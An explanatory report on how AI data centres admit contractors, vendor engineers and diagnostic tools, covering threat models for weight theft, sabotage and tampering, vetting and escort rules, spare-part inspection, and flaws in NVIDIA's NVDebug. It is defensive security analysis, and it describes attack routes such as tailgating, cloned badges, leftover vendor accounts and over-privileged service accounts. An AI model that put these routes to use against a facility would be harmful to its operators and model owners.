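# Contractors, Diagnostic Tools and Zero Trust in AI Data Centres

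## Why a sealed AI data centre still lets outsiders in

An AI compute facility is a data centre built mainly to train or run large AI models. It holds thousands of servers full of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), along with storage, networks, electrical plant and cooling. Operators guard these buildings closely, and for the most valuable models some security specialists now want the sensitive network cut off from the internet. People from other firms still have to go in, because chips fail, cables work loose and pumps wear out, and often the manufacturer holds the spare part or employs the only person who understands it. Each repair is therefore a legitimate reason for a person or a piece of equipment to access systems that the operator otherwise tries to keep out of reach.

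### The parts of the building

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body whose security guidance many companies follow, released a draft on AI data centres in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones. The computing zone contains the servers and accelerators, with very fast links between them. The data storage zone keeps the training data and the models. The access zone handles traffic with the outside, which includes checking the identity of users and administrators, taking in customers' requests and moving data in and out. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines and collect logs. From there they can also reach each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart or reprogram the server.

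These zones do not include the building, whose power and cooling run on operational technology (OT), the control systems for breakers, pumps, fans and similar equipment. Guo and Tomlinson leave OT, the site perimeter, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. This is a reasonable way to divide the drafting, but maintenance work crosses that boundary. For example, a plumber fixing a coolant leak inside a rack is working on the building while standing in the computing zone.

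### What an attacker could want

The most discussed target for theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a limit on outgoing network traffic can make copying them slow, but it does not stop somebody from carrying them out by hand on storage media.

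An attacker might instead want to change the model or the training that produces it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported that compromising any one hardware component could let an adversary alter the weights. An accident at Meta suggests that such a change might be hard to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty server that corrupted 32 consecutive parameters in a model with two trillion. The engineers had to trace the damaged values back to the server, and investigations of this type took from several hours to several days. A saboteur would presumably make a less obvious change than this fault, which nobody had tried to hide and which made the affected values jump by more than ten million.

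Outsiders can also stop the work. Guo and Tomlinson point out that an attack on power or cooling can deny service to the whole facility. Such an attack requires no access to data, so anyone who works on the electrical or mechanical plant could carry it out. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that rivals will have steeply growing reasons to sabotage one another once AI systems do much of AI research, because a developer that loses even days or weeks at that stage might never catch up. Nobody can yet check this forecast, but it explains why recent security proposals treat sabotage as seriously as theft.

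### Five levels of attacker

RAND's report also supplied the scale on which most of this discussion now runs. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system at each level should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who are being opportunistic, with moderate effort or no particular target.
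- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred a year.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states.

For maintenance, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Guo and Tomlinson count contractors as insiders, along with employees and administrators. A facility at SL2 may have good passwords, guarded doors and a visitor log but no real plan for a dishonest technician with a valid badge. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. SL3 also covers the whole supply chain, in which RAND's experts included the air conditioners.

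RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The scale has two weaknesses. First, RAND built it around the theft of weights and set aside integrity and availability, so a building could score well and still be easy to switch off. Thiergart and colleagues' draft covers all three. Second, the 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

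### What counts as sealed

A sealed facility keeps its sensitive network air-gapped, meaning unconnected to any external network, and admits only authorised people to its rooms. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes such a facility in detail. The equipment sits in "Red Zones", rooms with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone slipping in behind a colleague. The draft still allows vendors to enter under continuous escort, so the people authorised to enter can include outsiders.

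Two further terms help describe what remains open. An operational interface is any point where outside people, tools or connections touch the facility to keep it running. A latent access path is a route into protected systems that exists for maintenance, is rarely used and is often missing from the security plan. The terms overlap, but three cases show how they differ.

The lock on a server hall door, for example, is part of the seal, and the door becomes an operational interface whenever a visiting engineer walks through it. The door is not a latent access path, because guards watch it and the security plan covers it. A roof hatch that opens only when a crane delivers a new chiller is more likely to be one, even if the two have identical locks, because nobody has thought about the hatch since the building opened.

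A forgotten support account is the simplest example of a latent access path. A storage vendor's engineers might create a login while installing their system, and nobody deletes it after they leave. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, and one of them is an alternative, less secure method of logging in. In a sealed facility, nobody can reach this account from the internet, but a person who has got into the room could use it, as could a device they plug in. If the vendor can still log in from its own office, the facility was never sealed, even if its owner believed it was.

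The definitions are hardest to apply to the technician's laptop. Once a technician plugs it into a server's service port, the connection is an operational interface, and the port is a latent access path if the plan omits it. The facility still meets the letter of the definition of sealed, because no cable leads outside. But the laptop may have been on the internet yesterday and at another customer's site the day before, so software and data can cross the gap with a day's delay. RAND's SL5 benchmark bars outside devices from the isolated network, even when engineers need them to debug a critical fault. An operator who adopts that rule accepts longer outages. One who does not should treat the laptop as a temporary outside connection, and count everything that crosses the gap when judging whether the facility is sealed.

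### Why maintenance cannot stop

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in these facilities occur daily and sometimes hourly. Older public records from Meta fit that description. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these, for jobs such as upgrading firmware (a device's built-in software, which runs beneath the operating system). The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

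That makes 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day, or one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a facility with 100,000 GPUs should expect about 47 a day (419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar estimate of roughly one failure every 30 minutes.

Newer evidence suggests that failures rise only roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Yet a smaller run of theirs, on about 32,000 GPUs, had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, a common arrangement, that is about nine a day. Scaled up in proportion, it would be 29 a day at 100,000 GPUs, little more than a third of their estimate. New hardware can fail even more often. Microsoft researchers reported in *SIGMA* (2025) an average of 5.52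 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 newly introduced accelerators, around 70% of Meta's daily count on a tenth as many chips. Teams differ in what they record as a failure, so all these figures are rough, but "dozens a day" is a fair summary for the largest sites.

Failures matter this much because most large systems train synchronously. Every GPU must be healthy for any of them to make progress, and one fault sends the whole job back to its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by splitting the machines into large groups, so that the healthy groups can keep training while the damaged one recovers.

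Most failures probably do not need a visit, however. Meta's team needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days. *Leto* (2026) cites two other results. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. These figures are too far apart to treat either as typical. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) records 4,443 restarts that left the hardware usable, over 18 weeks on a cluster of 918 GPUs that mainly answered requests. The median recovery time was four minutes, and faults that required a GPU reset were rare.

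These figures mostly measure how quickly the work resumes, and a job can resume while the broken machine stays broken, so they don't show that automation is about to make the visiting technician unnecessary. *SIGMA* reports that by July 2025 Microsoft's system recovered from 97.83% of hardware-failure incidents without human help, by isolating the faulty machine, moving the job to healthy ones and opening a repair ticket. Somebody still had to do the repair, and *SIGMA* names the servicing schedules of outside accelerator technicians as the main limit on how long that took.

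*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives the most useful figures for estimating the number of repair visits. On average, about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month, and 5% did in the worst month. When the cause was the board that holds the GPUs, or the links between them, staff had to take the system out of the cluster, and in most cases the vendor fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff could change a failed memory module. With eight GPUs per server, as in Vela, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 12,500 servers. At Vela's average rate, about 250 of them would crash each month, or eight a day. This is a crude extrapolation from older chips, and it leaves out faults that slow a server without crashing it, but it is still a better guide to how much hands-on repair a site needs than the count of interruptions.

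IBM also kept roughly 10% of its machines in reserve. If every repair stopped, a reserve of that size would last about five months at the average crash rate and two months at the worst. An operator can therefore postpone repairs for a while, though not indefinitely, and group them together. This helps security because a few planned visits are easier to supervise than frequent urgent ones.

Spare servers help much less when the fault lies in the building. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) sorts the maintenance tickets of a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs into software faults (45.96%), hardware faults (41.05%) and faults in the facility or its environment (12.98%). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the node failures it describes to power faults, which the hosting provider fixed.

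Demand for outside help is also likely to peak early in a facility's life. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the open model OLMo 2, reports that both of the project's clusters needed an initial testing period, which uncovered problems as simple as badly seated cables, and calls the hardware vendors "indispensable" during it. A new site may therefore have the most outsiders in its server halls before its own staff have had much practice at watching them.

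### Who does the work

Who counts as an outsider depends on whose property is being protected. The developer that owns a model often rents its machines, so the operator's technicians are outsiders to the developer. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among the users, the model's owner and the operator, each of whom has something to protect from the others. Maintenance brings in more parties. Server makers and chip vendors send engineers to fix faults that the operator cannot, specialist firms maintain the cooling and electrical supply, and cleaners and builders work in or around the same rooms but have no reason to use the computers. The table shows a typical division of labour, though contracts vary and one firm may fill several of these roles.

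| Group | Usual reason to be there | Systems it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own staff | Changing memory, drives and cables; restarting and configuring machines | All four zones, including the management network and the logs |
| Server makers | Replacing boards and power supplies; commissioning new racks | Servers in the computing and storage zones, their firmware and service ports |
| Chip vendors | Diagnosing accelerators and the links between them | Accelerators, their firmware and drivers, and fault records |
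| Cooling firms | Servicing chillers and pumps; repairing leaks | Cooling plant and its OT, and coolant pipes inside the racks |
| Electrical firms | Testing and replacing switchgear, batteries and generators | Power supply and its OT, down to the feed for each rack |
| Cleaners | Keeping dust and debris away from equipment | No computer system, but the floors and aisles beside running servers |
| Builders | Extending or altering the site | Walls, doors, ducts and cable routes, and sometimes alarms and cameras |

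## People on site: repairs, vetting and escorts

Suppose a server in a rented AI compute facility keeps crashing, and the operator's staff trace the fault to the board that holds its GPUs. They can't repair the board, so the server's manufacturer sends an engineer with a replacement. The job is routine and takes perhaps three hours. Its steps show what an operator checks about an outsider and how much it takes on trust.

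### From the ticket to the server hall

A visit starts with a ticket, a record in the maintenance system that a particular machine needs work. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an outside firm cannot request access itself. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an approved employee must apply, give a business reason and name the layer of the building that the visitor needs to reach. The permission expires after a set time. This procedure confirms that an employee wants the visit, but not that the fault is real, which is harder to guarantee when monitoring software opens the tickets, as Microsoft's does. An attacker who could make a healthy server look faulty could bring an engineer on site. A more ordinary failure is to let people in without a ticket. In the opinion piece *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* (2025), Chamberlin says that many organisations still rely on shared credentials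 or blanket access rights, but gives no figures.

A guard at the gate checks the engineer's identity card. The card shows who the engineer is, but not who employs them, whether that employer sent them, or whether they know how to do the job.

On 26 September 2025, contractors were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries off the server floor of a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, when a battery ignited. The loss of the site crippled hundreds of government systems (Talib, 2025, *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder*). The two companies that had won the contract allegedly passed the work to a third, which passed it to two more. The main contractors also allegedly falsified staff records so that the subcontractors' workers appeared to be their own, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire*. State auditors later confirmed the chain of subcontracting. The two firms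 at the end of it had no licence and took no safety measures, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), and services took 95 days to return fully to normal.

Nobody has suggested that these workers meant any harm, but a hostile group could have entered by the same route, with genuine identity cards. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require main contractors to write the operator's security terms into their subcontracts. That helps when the contractor is honest, but it would have done little in Daejeon, where the law already prohibited the arrangement and the contractors allegedly hid it. The operator would be better protected by getting the engineer's name in advance, directly from the manufacturer, and turning away any substitute, even if the server stays broken for another day. Somebody inside the manufacturer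 could still lie, but workers from an unknown firm three contracts away could not get in just by turning up.

The engineer now receives a badge. *Data center security*, a report by Ascierto and Traver (2021) for Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres, warns that people share access cards when a card alone opens the door, and that specialist devices can clone some badges. A second factor, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, ties the badge more closely to its holder. It does not stop tailgating, where a second person follows the first through the door, so the interlocking doors also need sensors that detect an extra person between them. AWS also makes people badge out of its server rooms and sounds an alarm if they don't, which gives the guards a second chance to notice someone who slipped in.

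The guards themselves are often contractors, since data centres commonly hire outside firms to enforce physical security, according to Uptime Institute's *Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023). *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of insider cases written for nuclear security managers, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The figure comes from a 1990 RAND study, so it is a poor guide to the rate in a modern server hall, but it suggests that operators should vet contract guards at least as carefully as the engineers they let in.

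### At the rack

The most likely mistake inside the hall is probably opening the wrong server. The rows look alike, and some operators of shared buildings keep customer and server names off the equipment, which Ascierto and Traver recommend as a protection. This keeps information from snoops, but it also makes honest mistakes easier to make. An engineer who pulls a cable from a healthy machine can halt a training job, and one who does it deliberately can claim it was an accident.

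Google plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the data centre floor. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, last updated in 2024, describes machines with unneeded ports removed or disabled and stored data encrypted. Some racks are also in locked enclosures with alarms. If sensors detect that a rack door and a server case have both been opened, the system can stop sensitive programs on the machine, wipe their data and cut the rack off from the network.

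A genuine repair sets off the same two sensors, so the alarm is useful only if the system has a record of which server has an open ticket and staff have already moved that server's work elsewhere. The engineer can then open the correct server without setting off a response, while opening its neighbour brings a guard. Google Cloud says of its own system that an attacker who reaches a machine still cannot extract any data from it. That would not hold everywhere, since Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections sold with commercial accelerators are not meant to resist physical attacks.

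### Spare parts, failed parts and the way out

When a replacement board is delivered, most of the checks concern the package. Ascierto and Traver describe sites that reject any unannounced delivery, scan every package at the loading dock and lock it in a separate store until the recipient collects it. These steps stop someone from swapping the part on site, but they don't show whether it was sound when it left the factory or whether anyone tampered with it on the way.

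To test that assumption, Thiergart and colleagues ask for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use, with methods that include X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also want the operator to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a batch, for example to confirm that the chips reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Sampling works well against a flaw that every chip shares but is likely to miss a single altered part. If an attacker has tampered with one accelerator in a thousand and the operator examines 50, the chance of finding an altered one is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). An operator can reduce the risk at low cost by buying spares in bulk, storing them on site and choosing at random which one goes into which server. A supplier who has altered one board then cannot know where it will end up, as they could if an engineer brought it in for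 a named machine.

A failed part may still contain sensitive data. The large operators have established rules for drives. AWS keeps any storage device that has held customer data under its own control until staff have decommissioned it by the methods in NIST's guidance on erasing media. Google staff overwrite a retired drive with zeros and then verify that it is empty. If they cannot erase it, they store it securely until they can crush and shred it, as Google Cloud explains. Secure storage and destruction matter more for repairs, since a failed drive often cannot be overwritten. Outside auditors also review this work, but AWS's *Data Layer* describes interviews with staff about how they dispose of media. Such interviews can show that a procedure exists without showing that every drive went through it.

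Encryption makes a lost drive much less serious, because a thief cannot read the data without the key. A single drive also often holds only a fragment of a large model. The dangerous case is an unencrypted drive that somebody sets aside for wiping and then forgets, or sends back to the manufacturer in the same box as the board.

Failed accelerators are harder to deal with. Their main memory loses its contents without power, so the weights should not survive the journey back to the factory. But a board also has permanent storage for its firmware, and some accelerators contain a secret key that proves their identity to other machines. If the operator returns the board without deleting that identity from its list of trusted devices, whoever repairs the board could later present it as one of the facility's own machines. The manufacturer usually wants the failed board back to find the fault or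 honour the warranty. The operator can instead keep the board, which costs money and takes up storage space, or destroy it, which means nobody will learn whether the fault was an accident. For the most sensitive machines, keeping failed boards in a locked store for a few months seems the best compromise, because it preserves secrecy and the chance to examine them later.

Entry searches tend to be stricter than exit searches, since security staff mostly worry about weapons. Ascierto and Traver list metal detectors for arriving visitors, but the only one of their building measures that covers people leaving is the guards' record of computer serial numbers. A drive that holds terabytes fits in a pocket. Some sites destroy portable memory devices once the work is complete, and some customers' cages have a double mesh too fine to pass a memory stick through. An operator who fears the theft of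 model weights might learn more from the diamond mines and casinos that Bunn and Sagan describe, which assume that any employee may be a thief and inspect them accordingly.

### Before the walls close

Locks, cameras and alarms already work when a repair takes place, but most do not during construction, when electricians, plasterers, pipefitters and network installers all need to reach the same rooms at once. Ascierto and Traver observe that data centres commonly add security after construction, almost as an afterthought. Chamberlin similarly complains that assessments of sites that keep changing miss the temporary entrances and staging areas.

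There are no model weights to steal at this stage, so the main concern is what a worker might leave behind, such as a device inside a wall, an undocumented cable route or a copied key. In the best-known precedent, an insider at the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa placed explosives on a reactor's steel pressure vessel in 1982 and detonated them before the plant had begun operating. Bunn and Sagan, who describe the attack, also cite a US study that counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. The rate may differ at data centres, which mostly have not attracted political opponents as reactors have, but workers there have a similar opportunity to do damage.

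Thiergart and colleagues specify the room in detail, down to its soundproofing and the points where pipes and ducts pass through the walls, but they set no rule for vetting the crews who build it. Their draft borrows from the US government's standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence but leaves open which parts apply. This is a serious gap in a document that concentrates on measures with long lead times, because an operator can't easily inspect the inside of a shielded wall after a contractor has closed it, even though it can still rescreen its own staff.

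During commissioning, when vendors install and test the equipment, the machines are running and the access rules are often still provisional, because engineers need to move quickly between hundreds of racks. They create accounts, set temporary passwords and prop doors open. The safest approach is for the operator to change the locks and passwords when commissioning ends, before the first valuable model arrives. At the same time, it should delete every vendor account, compare the cabling with the drawings and reinstall the firmware from copies it trusts. If builders later return to extend the site, they should work behind a temporary wall with their own entrance, and the operator should repeat these steps before opening the new hall.

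### Who may enter alone

For people who come every day, Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, ranging from ordinary corporate access to custody of the model weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. From the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel. At the fifth, some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

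The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone changes role or monitoring turns up a concern. The US government collects its vetting questionnaire from cleared industry staff every five years, according to the *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) from DCSA, the agency that oversees those clearances. The two intervals are not directly comparable, because the government also vets people continuously between questionnaires. A private employer has access to far less information, which is one reason for it to repeat its screening more often.

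Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everybody else, including staff at the fourth level and every vendor, needs continuous escort by someone at the fifth, and the operator must log everything they do. These rules also apply to the operator's own hardware technicians. A technician who only changes memory modules and never touches a model would need either the same clearance as a custodian of the weights or an escort who has it.

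Thiergart and colleagues call this scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they list as an open question whether private vetting can ever suffice against the most capable states. An employer can interview references and search the records the law lets it see, but it cannot consult an intelligence agency's files. A foreign service that plans for years would presumably choose a recruit with a clean history. Their draft therefore suggests classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme that would include the security of staff and buildings.

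Government vetting would help, but it has failed in well-known cases. Bunn and Sagan note that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. They also describe Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian plant who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. No check at hiring could have caught him, because he decided to steal much later.

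The two-person rule works better against that kind of insider because it does not depend on knowing who is honest. It is weaker against coercion. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, two managers had to act together to open the vault. Thieves took hostages from both managers' families and left with £26 million. An AI developer that relies on pairs of custodians needs a way for either custodian to signal distress without the other or an observer noticing.

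The law also limits how closely a company may examine its workers. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an unresolved issue. California gives employees rights over the personal data their employer collects, and separately regulates background reports on a person's character. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as fingerprints or iris scans, which affects door locks as well as staff monitoring. The draft has no settled method for screening non-US citizens or people working outside the US to an equivalent standard, and many of the vendors' engineers are likely to be in one of those groups.

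### What an escort can stop

Our visiting engineer will never reach the fifth level, so the operator's main protection during the repair is the escort. This works only if the escort understands what the engineer is doing and can stop it.

US federal regulations for nuclear power plants, published online in the eCFR, require anyone escorting a working visitor to be "generally knowledgeable" of the activity and to report behaviour that might threaten safety. Each escort must be able to summon help quickly, and the plant must set a ratio of visitors to escorts in its security plan. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a trustworthy escort and for the operator to log the visit, but their draft does not require the escort to know anything about hardware. A researcher with custody of the model weights would qualify, but might not know which server ports an engineer has a reason to use.

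The work at Daejeon was formally supervised, but a lawmaker told a parliamentary hearing that the supervision log for the day of the fire contained only general information, according to The Asia Business Daily. Such a log shows that someone was assigned to watch, but not whether they understood that the work was dangerous or had the authority to stop it.

A knowledgeable escort is useful against a contractor opening a server that the ticket does not name, plugging in an unapproved device, or slipping a drive into a bag. An escort is much less useful against an altered replacement board, which looks exactly like a sound one, or a firmware change, because a few seconds of text on a screen can look normal even to an expert. Those cases require inspection of the part and technical checks on the server.

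Operators can strengthen escorting by having their own technician do the hands-on work while the visitor gives advice. The visitor then never touches the machine, but the technician needs to understand each step, because the benefit disappears if they merely follow orders. Critics raised this problem with Microsoft's "digital escorts", who entered commands on behalf of remote engineers.

An escort needs authority at least as much as knowledge. A crashed server costs money by the hour, the engineer may have another appointment, and the escort is often junior to the manager who wants the machine back. Bunn and Sagan list the habit of putting production before security among the common causes of past failures. An escort should therefore be able to stop the work on suspicion alone, and the manager responsible for the repair should not be able to overrule them on the spot.

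It is hard to say how often escorts fail. Large operators and banks hire penetration testers, specialists who try to get past the defences. Ascierto and Traver note that another department or a customer sometimes hires them so that the site's own managers do not know about the test, but they do not report success rates. Operators would learn more from a count of how many testers reached a rack while under escort than from most of the written procedures.

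### What heavier vetting costs

The simplest objection to these precautions is that sabotage hardly ever happens. Ascierto and Traver acknowledge that Uptime Institute had not recorded any data centre outages caused by sabotage in 27 years of collecting incident reports. Attempts to get in are more common. According to a study that Uptime Institute cites, about one in five data centres had experienced one over five years. The outage record deserves some weight, but it would not include a stolen copy of a model or a quietly altered server. Ascierto and Traver also concede that unauthorised acts could have caused some of the many incidents they classify as human error. The record also ends in 2021, when a training run was worth less than it is now.

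Delay is a more practical complaint. Microsoft's repairs already have to wait for outside accelerator technicians, and allowing only certain technicians on site would lengthen the wait. Requiring government clearance might lengthen it further. ExecutiveGov, citing a warning from Congress's auditors, reports that the US system for background investigations still lacks a fully reliable development schedule and could face more delays. For servers, though, keeping spare machines, as IBM does, makes the delay tolerable.

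Escorts also cost less than one might expect. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, roughly eight servers crash each day. If each needs a three-hour vendor visit with two top-level staff present throughout, escorting takes 48 staff hours a day, or six eight-hour shifts. Seven-day cover requires eight or nine full-time employees before holidays and sickness, which is a small number for a building with such expensive equipment. The harder task is finding eight or nine people who can pass the deepest screening, understand GPU servers and are happy to spend their working days escorting vendors.

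That shortage could undermine vetting. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009 after openly defending suicide bombers for years. The Army needed his specialty and was short of officers at his rank. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and his evaluations stayed positive. A data centre with three cleared technicians who can repair its accelerators will be reluctant to suspend one of them over an odd remark or an unexplained trip. Extra requirements, such as the US citizenship that AWS demands for access to its data centres for government customers, further reduce the number of eligible technicians.

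It makes more sense to reduce the number of people who need clearance. Google restricts entry to staff with a reason to be there, and says about 1% of its employees ever see the inside of a data centre. Under the nuclear rules in the eCFR, a contractor who needs frequent or extended access without an escort goes through the same vetting as the plant's employees and wears a distinctive badge, while occasional visitors stay under escort. An AI compute facility could do the same for the two or three vendor engineers who come every week, rather than treating them as new visitors each time.

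Strict access rules can also keep out safety inspectors. The Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection* reports that fire authorities could not inspect the Daejeon centre in the year before the fire because it was a "secure area". The centre later admitted unlicensed workers to move its batteries. An operator that vets repair engineers should clear a few fire and electrical inspectors at the same time, so that they can inspect the site before an emergency.

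## Diagnostic software and service equipment

Staff use diagnostic software to identify a faulty board before an engineer arrives with a replacement. The software reads a server's fault records, tests its parts and collects evidence for the manufacturer. It often needs administrator passwords, and staff usually send its output to another company. Engineers also carry the software into the facility on laptops and USB drives.

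### From a fault counter to a support bundle

NVIDIA's tools are a useful example because the company supplies most of the accelerators in large AI facilities and publishes the tools' manuals. For routine checks it offers DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager). NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes the tool's test suites, which become steadily more invasive. The quick checks cover drivers, permissions and the like. The stress tests raise a GPU's power use, temperature and memory traffic, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Staff would normally take a server out of a training job before running the stress tests.

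NVIDIA's Field Diagnostic, not DCGM, is meant to settle whether a GPU should go back to the factory. It tests the chip's calculating units, data transfers and all of its memory. In its *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide to returning faulty GPUs, NVIDIA asks customers to attach the test log and a "bug report", a set of system logs that a script gathers.

A fault in a modern server may involve several computers, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), so NVIDIA also provides NVDebug, which collects logs from all of them. Staff enter the addresses and passwords of the machines. NVDebug then logs in to the BMC over the out-of-band network and to the host (the server's main operating system). It runs collectors, small routines that each fetch one kind of record, and packs the results into a zip archive called the support bundle, which staff send to the vendor. Lenovo's *Collecting service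 data*, a guide to servicing racks of NVIDIA's GB300 machines, estimates that collecting one server's logs takes about ten minutes.

### Why the tools need administrator passwords

Many fault records are stored where ordinary users cannot read them, such as the operating system's internal log or the BMC's memory. According to NVIDIA's *The nvdebug Command-Line Interface*, NVDebug therefore needs an administrator account on the BMC, and another on the host if it is to collect the host's logs remotely. These passwords are more useful to an attacker than most of the logs, since a BMC administrator can restart or reprogram the server. NVDebug can also run on the host without a BMC password, but then it skips the BMC's records.

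Staff who need logs from a whole rack can put all the passwords in one configuration file. The sample file in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* gives several servers the same passwords by default. This is convenient, but anyone who copies the file from a technician's laptop gains access to all of those servers. The guide advises storing credentials securely but does not specify a method.

The two companies also disagree about how much power the host account should have. On Linux, the sudo program lets a user run commands as the administrator. NVIDIA lists the individual commands that NVDebug needs and warns operators never to let the account run every command without a password. Lenovo tells staff to allow this when they collect logs from several servers, and its instructions include no step to withdraw the permission once the archive is ready. A technician who follows them therefore leaves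 behind a latent access path, an account with full administrator rights that nobody needs until the next fault.

Even NVIDIA's shorter list lets the account run the nvflash utility with any options, including those that write firmware to a GPU. NVDebug's own collector seems to use nvflash only for a check, so an operator could restrict the entry to that check. NVIDIA also recommends recording every command that staff run through sudo, which would at least show an investigator what the account had done.

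### Four flaws in NVDebug

NVDebug handles administrator passwords, which makes it a natural target for attackers. In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in the program that affected all versions before 1.7.0. A less serious flaw had become public in June.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needed first | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23252 (June) | Gain access to restricted components and disclose information | Network access, high privileges and an action by a user | 4.5 |
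| CVE-2025-23342 (September) | Gain access to a privileged account | A low-privilege account on the machine and an action by a user | 8.2 |
| CVE-2025-23343 (September) | Write files to restricted components | A position on a neighbouring network, low privileges and an action by a user | 7.6 |
| CVE-2025-23344 (September) | Run code on the host as an ordinary user | A low-privilege account on the machine and an action by a user | 7.3 |

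The most serious of the three September flaws came from poorly protected credentials, according to NVIDIA's entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23342* (2025). The other two came from weak checks on input. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23343* (2025) describes a flaw in how NVDebug checked file paths, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-23344* (2025) describes one in how it checked text that it passed to the operating system as commands.

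All four flaws required user action, presumably running the tool, so an outsider with no foothold could not have exploited them alone. But needing a low-privilege account is a weak barrier in a shared cluster, where researchers, customers and contractors may all have one. Someone with such an account might only have to wait until a server failed and a technician ran NVDebug.

The US National Vulnerability Database rated the credentials flaw more severely than NVIDIA did, at 9.8 (GCVE, 2025), and gave the file-writing flaw the same score. In both cases it assumed that an attacker needed no account and no help from a user. NVIDIA's assessment is more plausible, because NVDebug runs only when somebody starts it and NVIDIA knows the code.

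The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation of any of the four flaws. However, it assessed the September flaws two days after their disclosure, and a state that used one against a few AI developers would try to keep it quiet. CISA's record is good evidence against widespread criminal use, but it tells us little about more selective attacks.

Accounts of the June flaw differ on what went wrong. The official description, repeated in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23252* (2025), mentions only access to restricted components. Cybersecurity Help's *Information disclosure in NVIDIA NVDebug tool* (2025) attributes the flaw to sensitive information in debugging data and suggests that an attacker could trick a victim into sharing it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23252* (2025) lists conditions for an attack that are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it.

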